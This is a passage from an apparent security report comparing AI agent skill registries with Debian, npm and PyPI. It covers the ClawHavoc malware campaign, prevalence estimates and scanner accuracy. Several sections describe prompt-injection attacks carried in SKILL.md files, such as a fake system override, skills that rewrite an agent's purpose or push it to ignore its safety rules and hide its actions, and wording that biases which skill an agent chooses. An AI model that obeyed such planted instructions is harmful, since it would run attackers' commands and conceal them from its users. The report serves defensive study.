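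A single skill can involve several services. For example, one skill listed on SkillsMP teaches agents to use ClawHub's command-line tool. GitHub hosts the skill, its metadata names an npm package to install, and the installed program downloads more skills from ClawHub. The four services have different rules about who may publish and what they check, and a user who starts at SkillsMP may depend on all of them.

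### Official marketplaces and commercial catalogues

Agent makers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also run marketplaces for their own agents. Anthropic's community marketplace is an index like skills.sh, except that each entry points to one screened commit. Changing an entry therefore promotes a new version, much as Debian moves a package from unstable to testing, but a program does the screening and no group of volunteers tries the new version first.

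Commercial catalogues of reviewed skills, such as Chainguard's, come closest to a distribution. The vendor decides which skills to include, so a publisher cannot add one just by opening an account, and customers can complain to the vendor if a bad one gets through. Chainguard already scans packages for malware in its Linux distribution, Wolfi. Like Debian, a commercial catalogue can hold only what its staff can review, and a user who wants an obscure skill will probably go back to an open registry or an index.

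### The cases compared

The table gives the position in late 2026. ClawHub's row describes community skills that it hosts itself.

| | Who may publish | Check before listing | New version available | Who controls the name | Files fixed? | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debian** | Vetted members, or others through a sponsor | A person reviews the first version | In testing after 2–10 days; in stable at the next release | Debian | Yes, by signed hashes | Debian removes or repairs it |
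| **AUR** | Anyone with an account | None | At once | The account that holds it | Build script only | Arch removes it |
| **npm** | Anyone with an account | Malware scan | After about 5 minutes | Account or organisation | Yes | npm removes the version |
| **PyPI** | Anyone with an account | Format and permissions | Within seconds | Account or organisation | Yes | PyPI quarantines or removes it |
| **ClawHub** | Anyone who meets the account rules | Several scanners and a language model | After the checks, usually minutes | The publisher's account | Yes, for each version | ClawHub hides or blocks it |
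| **skills.sh** | Anyone with a public repository | None; outside audits can remove it | When the branch changes | GitHub account | Only if the installer pins a commit | Vercel hides the listing |
| **SkillsMP** | Anyone with a public repository | At least two stars | When the branch changes | GitHub account | Only if the installer pins a commit | Author can delete the repository |
| **Anthropic's community marketplace** | Anyone whose plugin Anthropic admits | Automated screening | When the entry changes | Anthropic | Yes, by commit | Anthropic removes the entry |

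Suppose Alice changes receipt-table on Monday morning so that it installs one more Python package. If she saves the change to the main branch of her repository, anyone who then installs the skill through skills.sh can get it immediately. On ClawHub, she has to publish a new version and wait for the scanners, so it is probably available the same morning. If she has a plugin in Anthropic's marketplace, its users keep the old commit until the marketplace entry changes. If receipt-table were a Debian package, its maintainer, who might not be Alice, would have to upload the new version, which would reach testing between Wednesday and the following Thursday, though users of stable might wait two years.

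Most public skill catalogues therefore follow the open-registry model, since anyone can publish and the author decides when to release. The indexes are looser than npm or PyPI and resemble the AUR, except that AUR publishers need an account on the service that lists their packages. ClawHub was close to an unreviewed registry at the start of 2026 and is now a moderated one, much like npm since July. It is stricter than npm in one respect, because an ordinary release never becomes public if the scanners cannot finish checking it.

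The main exceptions are marketplaces that pin each skill to a specific commit and commercial catalogues whose staff choose the contents. Even these lack parts of the Debian model. Debian expects a maintainer to look at each new version and take responsibility for it, and people who use its unstable release run into problems before ordinary users do. In a public skill registry, ordinary users are the first to install a bad version.

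### What "curated" means

Several catalogues call their skills curated, but the word can refer to quite different work.

On skills.sh, "curated" describes the publisher. The site's *API Reference* defines the curated set as skills from the companies and organisations that make the product concerned, such as a database company's skill for its own database. This is useful protection against imitators, and the company probably knows its product better than a stranger does. But it doesn't mean that anyone at Vercel has read the files. The company, or anyone who takes over its GitHub account, can also change them later.

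A "curated marketplace" is often a file in a git repository that lists other repositories. The curator may have read only the name, the description and perhaps the introduction on GitHub before adding a link. If the link doesn't specify a commit, users get the author's latest version. A curator who read every line of receipt-table in March would not have reviewed any changes the author made before users installed it in June.

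When the list includes a commit, the approval covers particular files. How much that approval means still depends on what the curator did before recording the commit, such as reading the files carefully, running an automatic scan or checking that the skill loads. The extra package in Alice's new version would still come from outside the approved folder.

Debian members select packages, keep their own copies and stay responsible for them. But even this curation consists largely of checks on licences and names, as Debian's NEW queue shows. Readers who see a skill catalogue described as "curated" and think of Debian may expect a security review that Debian itself doesn't promise.

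ClawHub lets publishers add topics to their skills but rejects 16 topic names, including "curated", "verified", "audited", "official" and "staff-pick". Otherwise, publishers could give their own skills these labels, and users browsing by topic might mistake them for ClawHub's judgment. The rule covers only topics, but ClawHub separately forbids publishers from misleading users about a skill's security or its connection with another organisation.

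Users can tell what a "curated" label covers by checking whether the author can change what they receive after the curator grants it. If so, the label covers a publisher or a link rather than the files. Even when it does cover the files, users still need to find out what the curator looked for.

### Controls that skill registries lack

Skill registries have adopted automatic scanning quickly, but several other controls that npm and PyPI now have are missing or only partly there.

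ClawHub offers trusted publishing, which doesn't require a stored token, for plugins but not for skills. Its ready-made GitHub workflow for skills uses a stored ClawHub token, and anyone who steals that token can publish as its owner until someone cancels it. Plugins still need a token for their first release and for releases that start automatically from a new git tag. The division follows an old idea that only program code, which plugins can contain, is dangerous. But a SKILL.md file can tell an agent to run any command the agent has permission to run.

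npm can hold a release until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. ClawHub also has a pending stage, but it ends automatically when the scans pass, without the publisher confirming that they made the release. skills.sh and SkillsMP have no pending stage, so a change to the repository is enough to publish an update.

OpenClaw's documented options for installing skills don't include a cooldown (a minimum age for releases), and Vercel's tool looks for the latest state of the branch. A cooldown for skills on GitHub would have to rely on git's dates, which can make a new release look old. A registry like ClawHub could supply a reliable date because it receives each release itself.

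An npm lockfile can reproduce an old installation because npm normally keeps old versions. ClawHub keeps them too, and its command-line tool can pin a skill so that updates skip it. But pinning a version doesn't guarantee the same files unless the downloads are also verified. GitLab's *ClawHub package downloads are not enforced with integrity verification* (April 2026) warned that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without verifying their hashes. OpenClaw now records hashes of installed skill files and uses them to detect local changes before an update, though skills installed before this feature existed need one forced update first.

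npm can provide evidence of which repository and build produced a package. Skills often need less evidence of origin, because the files in the repository are the files that users install. ClawHub's verification command gives the exact source commit when ClawHub has established it, and doesn't present an address as verified when only the publisher has supplied it. The skill indexes mostly rely on a link to GitHub, which shows where the files are now but, without a commit, can't show what somebody installed last month.

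npm permanently retires the name and version number of a removed package, but ClawHub's rules in May 2026 reserved a skill's name for only 30 days after its owner deleted it. At the time, users installed skills by a short name alone, so a stranger could wait a month and publish a different skill under a name that old instructions still mentioned. ClawHub addresses now include the publisher's name, which makes this harder. The indexes are also vulnerable to the reuse of old GitHub names, which weakened npm's trusted publishing, because a tool that identifies a skill only by its address would download the new owner's files.

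## Do skills face the same attacks as packages, or new ones?

Most malicious skills found so far work much like malicious packages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Nearly all either put ordinary malware on the user's computer or stole passwords and keys. Only 12, or 1.7 percent, targeted the agent itself, for example by giving it a new goal. But two accounts published 569 of the 703, so the collection mainly shows what a few attackers chose to do. Skills also allow attacks that packages don't, even if few attackers have used those methods yet.

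### ClawHavoc and other deceptive names

In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those belonged to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Each ClawHavoc skill looked like a useful, well-documented tool. Under "Prerequisites", its SKILL.md file listed a helper program that the user had to install first. The helper was malware, either a trojan that recorded keystrokes on Windows or, on a Mac, Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data, documents and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can buy Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

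The other six skills used different methods. Two were working tools for searching a betting market, with an added line of code that gave the attacker control of the computer. Three prompted the user to install a fake login tool. The last was disguised as a weather skill and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

Koi counted 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, such as clawhubb and cllawhub, the same trick as crossenv on npm. Most of the others had names that people might search for, such as "wallet-tracker" or "youtube-summarize", rather than misspellings. The attackers uploaded more than 20 copies of some of these, adding a few random characters to the end of each name, so anyone who searched ClawHub for a common task was likely to see several. A check for names that closely resemble popular ones would have missed most of the campaign, but Debian's requirement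 for a sponsor and a reviewer would probably have stopped it.

ClawHub's minimum account age had not kept the attackers out. The Hacker News reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a way to report skills, and that ClawHub automatically hides any skill reported by more than three people. The attacks continued. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill called clawhub, with 7,743 downloads, which disappeared from the registry on 3 February. A Snyk engineer found a renamed version later that day. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners, among more than 10,700.

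Names can also mislead by borrowing someone else's reputation. In June 2026 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. The same month, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a variation in which someone claims a publisher name that users would associate with another person or company. Adding the publisher's name to a skill's address therefore helps only if users know which publisher to expect. GitHub advises companies to claim their own scope on npm before a stranger does, and that advice is just as useful on ClawHub.

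### Abandoned repositories and leftover copies

A stranger may be able to take over a skill's address by registering a GitHub name its owner has given up, as with npm's trusted publishing. GitHub redirects the old links until someone registers the name, and it prevents reuse only for repositories that had enough downloads.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven repositories with at least five stars that an attacker could have taken over by registering a free account name and recreating the repository. Listings for 121 skills pointed to these repositories, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, another index. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads and the highest was 2,032. The researchers registered the names themselves so that nobody else could, but did not create the repositories, so the redirects still worked. They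 did not report any actual takeover. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores the files of its own skills.

Skills are also harder to withdraw than packages because people copy the folders between repositories. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found one malicious payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. It also found that after the owners of 107 repositories deleted passwords or keys they had published by accident, the same secrets remained in more than 50 copies made by other people. npm can stop serving a bad version, but GitHub has no list of every copy of a skill.

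### Why estimates run from 0.16 to 47 percent

Published figures for the share of bad skills differ by a factor of almost 300, mostly because they count different things.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the most demanding definition of a malicious skill in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest, a similar index. They searched the files for suspicious patterns, with help from a language model, and kept 4,287. They ran each one in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded what the skill did. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two researchers agreed that 157 were malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools that need unusual access, such as password managers.

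Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and found that 520 exposed passwords, keys or other credentials. Of these, 437 did so because the author had been careless, and the other 83 were malicious.

In two other counts, people checked what a scanner had flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, which flagged 620. Two researchers confirmed 400 of them. In *Technical Report* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, almost all from ClawHub, and confirmed 76 by hand. They said 76 was not the total, because they did not have time to check everything the scanner flagged.

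The highest figure, 46.8 percent, is the share of ClawHub skills that its scanners marked as suspicious when Holzbauer and colleagues collected the results in early 2026.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two indexes | Harmful behaviour when run, confirmed by two people | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | Flagged by a tool, then confirmed by hand | 400 | About 0.3% |
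| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 sampled from SkillsMP | Malicious and exposes credentials | 83 | 0.5% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, almost all from ClawHub | Flagged by a tool, then confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 17,022 | Exposes credentials by mistake | 437 | 2.6% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Judged malicious by Koi | 824 | Under 8% |
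| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Judged malicious by Koi | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | At least one critical warning from a scanner | 534 | 13.4% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's scanned skills | Marked suspicious by ClawHub's scanners | – | 46.8% |

A vulnerable skill is one that an attacker could exploit, even if its author meant no harm. For example, its instructions might make the agent put a secret key into a visible command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues separate vulnerable skills from malicious ones. They found 1,467 skills with some kind of security issue, but Snyk (2026) announced the study under a headline that included the words "1467 Malicious Payloads".

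Something similar happened to the 46.8 percent figure. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) cites reports that up to 47 percent of ClawHub skills "exhibit malicious behavior or security issues", but Holzbauer and colleagues had presented the figure as a probable sign of false alarms. They took skills flagged by two of their own scanners and checked whether the suspicious behaviour made sense in the context of the surrounding project. Only 15 of 2,887 cases, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious.

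The 0.52 percent is a share of the skills already flagged, not of all skills. It excludes ClawHub, which doesn't provide the surrounding project, so it can't be used to estimate how many of ClawHub's own warnings were false. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

The share of malicious skills found also depended heavily on where the researchers looked. SkillsMP and skills.rest index skills that already exist on GitHub, whereas the ClawHavoc attackers uploaded directly to ClawHub. Without that campaign, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24 percent, close to the figures for the indexes.

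Some reported shares of malicious skills differ only because they use different totals. Ou and colleagues quote Cisco as saying that the ClawHavoc campaign planted over 800 skills, about 20 percent of ClawHub. That implies a registry of around 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 when Koi counted 824 malicious ones. Unit 42 cites another early figure of about 17 percent of the skills analysed by the security company Bitdefender.

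The low figures may be too low. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 skills that had looked suspicious but done nothing harmful in the test, and about 2 percent were attacks they had missed. If that share held for all 4,130 such skills, there would be about 80 more attacks, which would raise the rate from 0.16 to about 0.24 percent. But 93 percent of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within the one-minute test, and nobody knows how many of those were harmful. The researchers call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound.

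In early 2026, probably at least one in every 200 to 600 skills on the GitHub-based indexes was malicious, as were about one in eight on ClawHub for a few weeks. These rates don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because attackers can easily upload many copies. A single attacker was responsible for 54 percent of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical warnings among the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but they did find malicious skills with high download counts on ClawHub. Attackers can inflate those counts, so popularity offers only limited protection.

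### Instructions as payload

Some differences between skills and packages only let a familiar attack do more damage. Others weaken the comparison, because a defence that works for packages fails for skills.

A malicious package does harm when its code runs, but a malicious skill may need no code, because the agent reads SKILL.md and may follow any instructions in it. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 12 to 16 percent of the skills from skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, and in 44 percent of those from ClawHub. A traditional malware scanner therefore has no program to examine in most skills. Skills also have no equivalent of npm's decision to stop running install scripts by default, because a paragraph of English can do the job of an install script, as it did in ClawHavoc.

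Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in the 157 malicious skills they studied, with 84 percent in SKILL.md and only 8.5 percent in scripts. Many of the elements in SKILL.md were ordinary commands to download and run a program, so the attacks are less new than they look. About a third of all the elements were attempts to influence the agent, for example by making it ignore its rules or hide its actions.

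Other studies differ widely on how common such attempts are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, in 91 percent of their confirmed malicious skills. Guo and colleagues put only 1.7 percent of theirs in the categories for attacks on the agent's goals, identity or rules. The two studies probably describe much the same skills but classify them differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which could include a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues classify a fake prerequisite by its result, as malware delivery.

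The 12 skills that did attack the agent are worth a closer look:

- One, called project-init, changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.
- Two, moltbookagent and publish-dist, tried to rewrite the agent's purpose and have it collect other agents' instructions and recruit them.
- Another opened with a supposed system override that told the agent to run commands without explaining them.

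Packages have a counterpart to project-init, although Guo and colleagues argue that they have none for any of these attacks. The malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework on PyPI used a file that Python runs every time it starts. Rewriting an agent's purpose is new, since an ordinary program has no stated purpose that a text file could change. It is also harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues listed moltbookagent and publish-dist as malicious but noted that moltbookagent took no malicious action itself. It put hidden characters into the agent's messages and tried to persuade the agent to ignore its safety rules.

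Malicious instructions are less reliable than malicious code. To build a test set for scanners, Guo and colleagues created thousands of malicious skills and ran them with a real agent in an isolated environment. The attack worked in 94.5 percent of the skills that contained malicious code, but in only 75.8 percent of those that relied on instructions. When they hid the instructions, for example in comments or invisible characters, the rate fell to 62.5 percent. Part of the gap may be due to how they measured success, since code leaves traces in files and network traffic, while a language model had to judge whether the agent had obeyed an instruction.

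This unreliability makes a skill harder to test. If an agent ignores a malicious instruction during a trial, another model, or the same model on another task, may still follow it. Debian's automatic tests and waiting period depend on a program behaving roughly the same way for testers as for everyone else.

Hashes, signatures and pinning work as well for text as for code. A skill may even be easier to read than a package, since it is often short and in plain English. Deciding whether its requests fit its purpose is harder, and ClawScan faces the same difficulty. In some attacks, neither the instructions nor the script looks harmful alone. For example, the agent prepares a file by following the instructions, and the script then uses that file to do damage. Attackers have split malware across several npm packages in a similar way. Chen and colleagues found 76 percent of the credential leaks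 in their sample only by reading the description and the code together.

### Permissions the agent already holds

An installed skill normally acts with whatever access the agent has. This is ambient authority, in which a program can use every permission of the process it runs in without asking for each one. Unit 42 warns that because nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, installing a malicious skill can give an attacker control of the agent's logged-in accounts.

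A malicious skill gives an attacker much the same access as a malicious package, since code in an npm package can also read any file that the user can read. But people connect OpenClaw to their email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes, so a malicious skill may be able to read and send messages as the user without stealing a password. The potential harm is greater, but the same defences apply, such as giving the agent a limited account or asking the user before sensitive actions.

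Debugging output creates a risk in skills that experience with packages would not predict. Programmers often make a script print extra information while they look for a bug. In an ordinary program this text goes to the screen or a log file, which is bad practice if it includes a password. When an agent runs the script, the text usually goes into the model's input as well. If Alice leaves a line in extract.py that prints the password for the company's expense system, the password becomes part of the conversation, and anyone who can ask the agent a question or give it a hidden instruction may be able to obtain it.

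Chen and colleagues found that this kind of logging caused 73.5 percent of the leaks they attributed to carelessness. A reviewer used to packages might consider such a line untidy and let it through.

### Content from outside the folder

A skill can rely on several package managers. Receipt-table uses pip, and a more complex skill might also install an npm package and download a program from a website. A lockfile for the Python packages would not cover the others. A package can also install software from outside its registry through an install script, but its normal dependencies come from its own registry. Debian reviews a new dependency like any other new package, but no skill registry promises to review everything a skill installs. Because outside installations are normal for skills, a malicious one stands out less. In the collection of 703 malicious skills, 86 percent used a fake prerequisite.

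Other skills fetch new instructions while they run. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, tells the agent to check the Moltbook website every few hours for a newer version and copy its instructions over the old ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever runs the site could use this to give harmful instructions to the agents of all 1.5 million users, though they did not accuse Moltbook of doing so. Anyone who approves the skill is in effect approving all its later instructions too.

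AWS described malicious packages that do something similar by downloading a script from the attacker's server. In a package this is a warning sign, but Moltbook's skill does it openly and for a plausible reason. Remote instructions or code appeared in 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills and in 21 percent of the confirmed malicious ones. Snyk's researchers advise authors to put everything a skill needs in its folder and leave updates to the registry.

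Even a skill with fixed instructions can bring in hostile text. Receipt-table reads PDFs, some of them from strangers, and a dishonest supplier could put a sentence in a receipt that tells the agent to send the user's files somewhere. To attack an ordinary PDF program, the supplier would need to find a bug in the code, which the author could fix with an update. An agent can mistake the receipt's text for an instruction even when it is reading the receipt as it should. On ClawHub, 17.7 percent of skills handled outside content that an attacker could use in this way, as did 9 of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Most of these skills are not malicious.

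The package comparison is weakest for skills that read the web. When a distribution or registry checks a package and fixes its contents, it has checked most of what will run. But an agent using such a skill may follow text written after the review. Holding the skill's files for a week, scanning them and pinning them don't check that text.

### When the agent chooses

A programmer usually decides which package to use, even if the installer then picks the version, but an agent may choose a skill itself, either from those installed or from a registry it searches. In making that choice, it relies heavily on the publisher's description.

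Saha and colleagues tested whether a publisher can influence this choice by changing only the wording. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They made four copies of each skill that worked exactly the same way, and added one sentence to each copy's description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to prefer it, claimed its author actively maintained it, or claimed it was safe and trustworthy.

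They then gave an agent the original and one copy, with a task that suited both, and recorded which it chose. Five tasks per pair gave 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. An agent with no preference would have chosen the copy half the time. On average the agents chose it in 77.6 percent of trials, and every model preferred it. Exaggerated abilities and direct commands worked best, but the claims about maintenance and safety also had an effect.

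The experiment shows that when two skills are otherwise similar, a publisher can get its own chosen by making a claim that nobody has checked. It does not show that an agent will pick a malicious skill 77.6 percent of the time. The two skills were identical except for a sentence that promised more, so choosing the one with that sentence was fairly sensible, and a person might have done the same. A real search offers more candidates, which differ in quality, publisher and popularity. Three of the four models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

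The same researchers found that a publisher can also get a skill into the search results by adding a short phrase to its SKILL.md. Registries often rank skills by how close their text is in meaning to the user's query. When an automated search chose the phrase, the modified skill scored higher than the original in 86 percent of cases. With a formula modelled on ClawHub's, which also rewards downloads, the modified skill still won 74 percent of the time if it had an average number of downloads. A new skill with no downloads won 94 percent of the time at launch but only 40 percent an hour later, once competing real skills had collected some downloads.

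Packages also face attacks that exploit the choices of AI assistants, such as slopsquatting. But many of the protections against deceptive packages concern names, including scopes, limits on reusing deleted names, and checks for similar spelling. None of these would catch a skill with an honest, original name and an inflated description. Distributions handle this better because a maintainer has already decided which programs to include, and in Debian a program's author cannot change the package's description without going through the maintainer.

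Claude Code has an option that lets only the user invoke a skill, but it gives little protection against a dishonest publisher because the publisher writes the metadata that turns it on.

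## Can reviewers and scanners keep up with the number of skills?

Most public skills have no equivalent of a Debian maintainer. Whether they could have one depends on how many skills there are, how long each takes to check, and how much of that work software can do.

### Reading every skill once

ClawHub opened in January 2026 and had more than 58,800 skills by 24 April, according to Nesbitt's workshop talk *AI vs Package Management* (2026). Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would take 29,400 hours, or roughly 16 person-years at about 1,800 hours a year. The registry has grown since, and Yang, Ying and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from it for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). They also report that SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files, though many are probably copies.

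| Catalogue | Skills | Hours at 30 minutes each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, April 2026 | 58,800 | 29,400 | 16 |
| ClawHub, November 2026 | 85,130 | 42,565 | 24 |
| skills.sh, June 2026 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 167 |
| SkillsMP, November 2026 | 4 million | 2 million | 1,100 |

The assumed half hour is generous for a typical skill. *SkillsBench* (2026) measured about 767,000 skills and found a median SKILL.md of 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words. About 60 percent of the skills had no other file. A reviewer could read the median one in five minutes and spend the rest of the time comparing its requests with its stated purpose. But some skills are far larger, and the biggest exceeded 1.6 gigabytes. The estimate also covers only the skill's folder. To approve receipt-table thoroughly, a reviewer would also need to look at pdfplumber, which would have its own maintainer in Debian.

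ClawHub already has more entries than Debian 13, which has just under 70,000 packages, although a typical Debian package contains much more code. More than 1,000 people work on Debian. If 1,000 people divided ClawHub's skills equally, each would have 85 to read, which would take about 43 hours. An organisation of Debian's size could therefore manage a first pass through them.

Keeping up afterwards would be harder. Between Nesbitt's talk and the collection by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub grew by about 26,000 skills, or at least 130 a day. Reviewing the new skills would occupy about 13 people full time. If authors changed each skill four times a year and each change took ten minutes to check, reviewing updates would occupy another 32. Debian spreads this work among people who mostly look after a few programs they know, whereas a ClawHub reviewer would be reading strangers' skills for tasks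 she may never do herself.

Reviewers can skip identical copies of a skill they have already reviewed. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from Guo and colleagues' collection of 703 malicious skills and were left with 193. A reviewer who rejected one copy could use its hash to reject the others.

Experts who review the same skills can also disagree about which are malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and agreed about only 95. They judged 34 to be harmless and put the other 28 in intermediate groups because the author's intent was unclear or an honest skill could still do damage. Liu and colleagues relied on what a skill did when it ran, whereas Yang and colleagues also required evidence of bad intent. A registry would need to settle on one definition before its reviewers could be consistent.

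### Reviewing only what people use

Most skills have few users. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia et al., 2026) examined about 118,000 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and found 15,063 with more than 100 downloads. Reviewing only those would take about four person-years, compared with 33 for all of them. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that most of 26,502 ClawHub skills had 30 to 60 downloads and that fewer than 10 percent had more than 1,000. One person could review the skills with more than 1,000 downloads in under a year.

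The time saved depends on where the download cutoff is set. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) counted 123,319 English-language skills on skills.sh, of which 58,311 had at least ten downloads a week. Reviewing all 58,311 would again take 16 person-years. Some of those downloads may be automated, as they were for crossenv on npm, but many people may also be using skills that few others want.

A popularity threshold also works against attackers who inflate a skill's download count to attract users, because the extra downloads bring the skill closer to review. But the ClawHavoc attackers uploaded many similar skills, each of which could stay below the threshold. Every new skill also starts below it, so the first users would install the skill before anyone had reviewed it.

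Registries could vet publishers instead of skills, but on ClawHub this would save little work. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) studied 6,309 listings from two marketplaces. The average publisher had 1.7 listings on ClawHub and 4.1 on SkillsMP, and the median across both was one. Publishers in the skills.sh data in *From Anatomy to Smells* averaged about 15 skills each. Vetting publishers on skills.sh would mean 8,808 decisions instead of 133,149, but each approval would also cover whatever the publisher, or a thief with the publisher's account, released later.

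### What scanners catch

Scanners can easily handle the volume, but accuracy is a harder problem. *SkillsMetric* (2026) applied fixed rules to the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills at 142 a second, or about 16 minutes in total. Scanners that use a language model are slower. SkillLite, built by Ou and colleagues, takes about 27 seconds a skill, so one computer could check all of ClawHub in about 27 days, and several could share the work.

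*MalSkills* describes a scanner that looks for connections between a skill's files. It first uses 2,665 fixed rules, and a language model that reads the text, to list sensitive operations such as reading a password file, running a command or contacting a server. It then builds a graph showing which operations handle the same data, compares the graph with known harmful patterns, and uses a language model to interpret the result. This helps when the evidence is spread across files, for example when SKILL.md asks the agent to collect diagnostic information, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials, and a script uploads everything collected.

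The researchers tested it on 100 malicious skills from ClawHub and 100 popular skills they assumed were harmless. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the popular ones. Without the language model's final interpretation, it wrongly flagged 49. With other language models, it caught between 70 and 95 and wrongly flagged between 5 and 24.

In early 2026, they ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and review confirmed 400 of its 620 alarms. Of those 400 skills, 262 came from registries that already had security checks: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and 7 from skills.sh. ClawHub has since changed its scanners and now checks skills before release, so these results are weak evidence about its current defences.

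Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to compare scanners on a wider range of attacks. It combines their 703 real malicious skills with 27 from scanners' own test files and 3,214 written by a language model, for a total of 3,944. They kept a generated skill if a trial run with an agent left the expected signs of attack, or if a second language model was at least 70 percent confident that the attack had occurred. If an attack consisted only of instructions, they also kept the skill when the agent noticed the attack and refused. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

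The comparison set was the 4,000 most downloaded ClawHub skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, all treated as harmless. The scanner with the best overall score, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000. VirusTotal flagged only four of the 4,000 but caught just 21.6 percent of the malicious skills.

On the 703 real attacks alone, however, VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent. Most of those skills delivered known malware, which antivirus programs are good at recognising. A registry that tested scanners only on past attacks might therefore choose one that missed most other kinds. Attacks written as instructions were harder for most scanners to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard, the Tencent scanner that ClawHub uses under the name A.I.G, caught 99.2 percent of attacks in code but 74.8 percent of those in instructions.

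Later studies confirm that results vary with the test:

- Cisco's scanner, without a language model, caught 73 of 80 malicious skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model raised the false alarms to 40.
- *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tried scanners on skills from sources kept out of training. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6 percent of the attacks and flagged 62.4 percent of the harmless skills. Cisco's offline rules flagged 1.1 percent of the harmless skills but caught only 2.5 percent of the attacks.
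- *SkillScreen* (2026) likewise found that false alarms rose sharply for every trained scanner when the harmless skills came from an unfamiliar collection.

Yang and colleagues found that false alarms often came from treating an operation such as reading a password as malicious without checking whether the skill needed it. In some of the misses, the scanner had found the harmful part but rated it as minor or dismissed it at a later step. Some of these failures can be fixed. When they rewrote the instructions for Skill Vetter, a scanner that is itself an agent skill, its average score improved in eight of nine settings. But a scan before installation cannot check text that the agent will fetch later.

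### Alarms when attacks are rare

The share of a scanner's alarms that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are, as well as on the scanner. Suppose a scanner catches 90 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 skills, Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16 percent implies 160 malicious ones. The scanner catches 144 of them and wrongly flags 4,992 of the 99,840 harmless skills. Only 144 of its 5,136 alarms, or 2.8 percent, are correct.

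At about 12 percent, the rate Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, there would be 12,000 malicious skills. The same scanner would catch 10,800 and wrongly flag 4,400, so 71 percent of its alarms would be correct. In general, if p is the share of malicious skills, r the share of them that the scanner catches and f the share of harmless skills it flags, the share of correct alarms is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

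The table applies this formula to published test results. The *SkillGate* (2026) figures come from that scanner's own evaluation.

| Scanner | Tested by | Attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms per 100,000 skills at 0.16% malicious | Correct alarms at 0.16% | Correct alarms at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | – | 90% | 5% | 5,100 | 2.8% | 71% |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% | 130 | 26% | 97% |
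| SkillGate | *SkillGate* | 76.9% | 1.1% | 1,250 | 9.8% | 90% |
| SkillLite | Ou and colleagues | 86.9% | 5.1% | 5,200 | 2.7% | 70% |
| Skill Vetter | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% | 6,400 | 2.3% | 67% |
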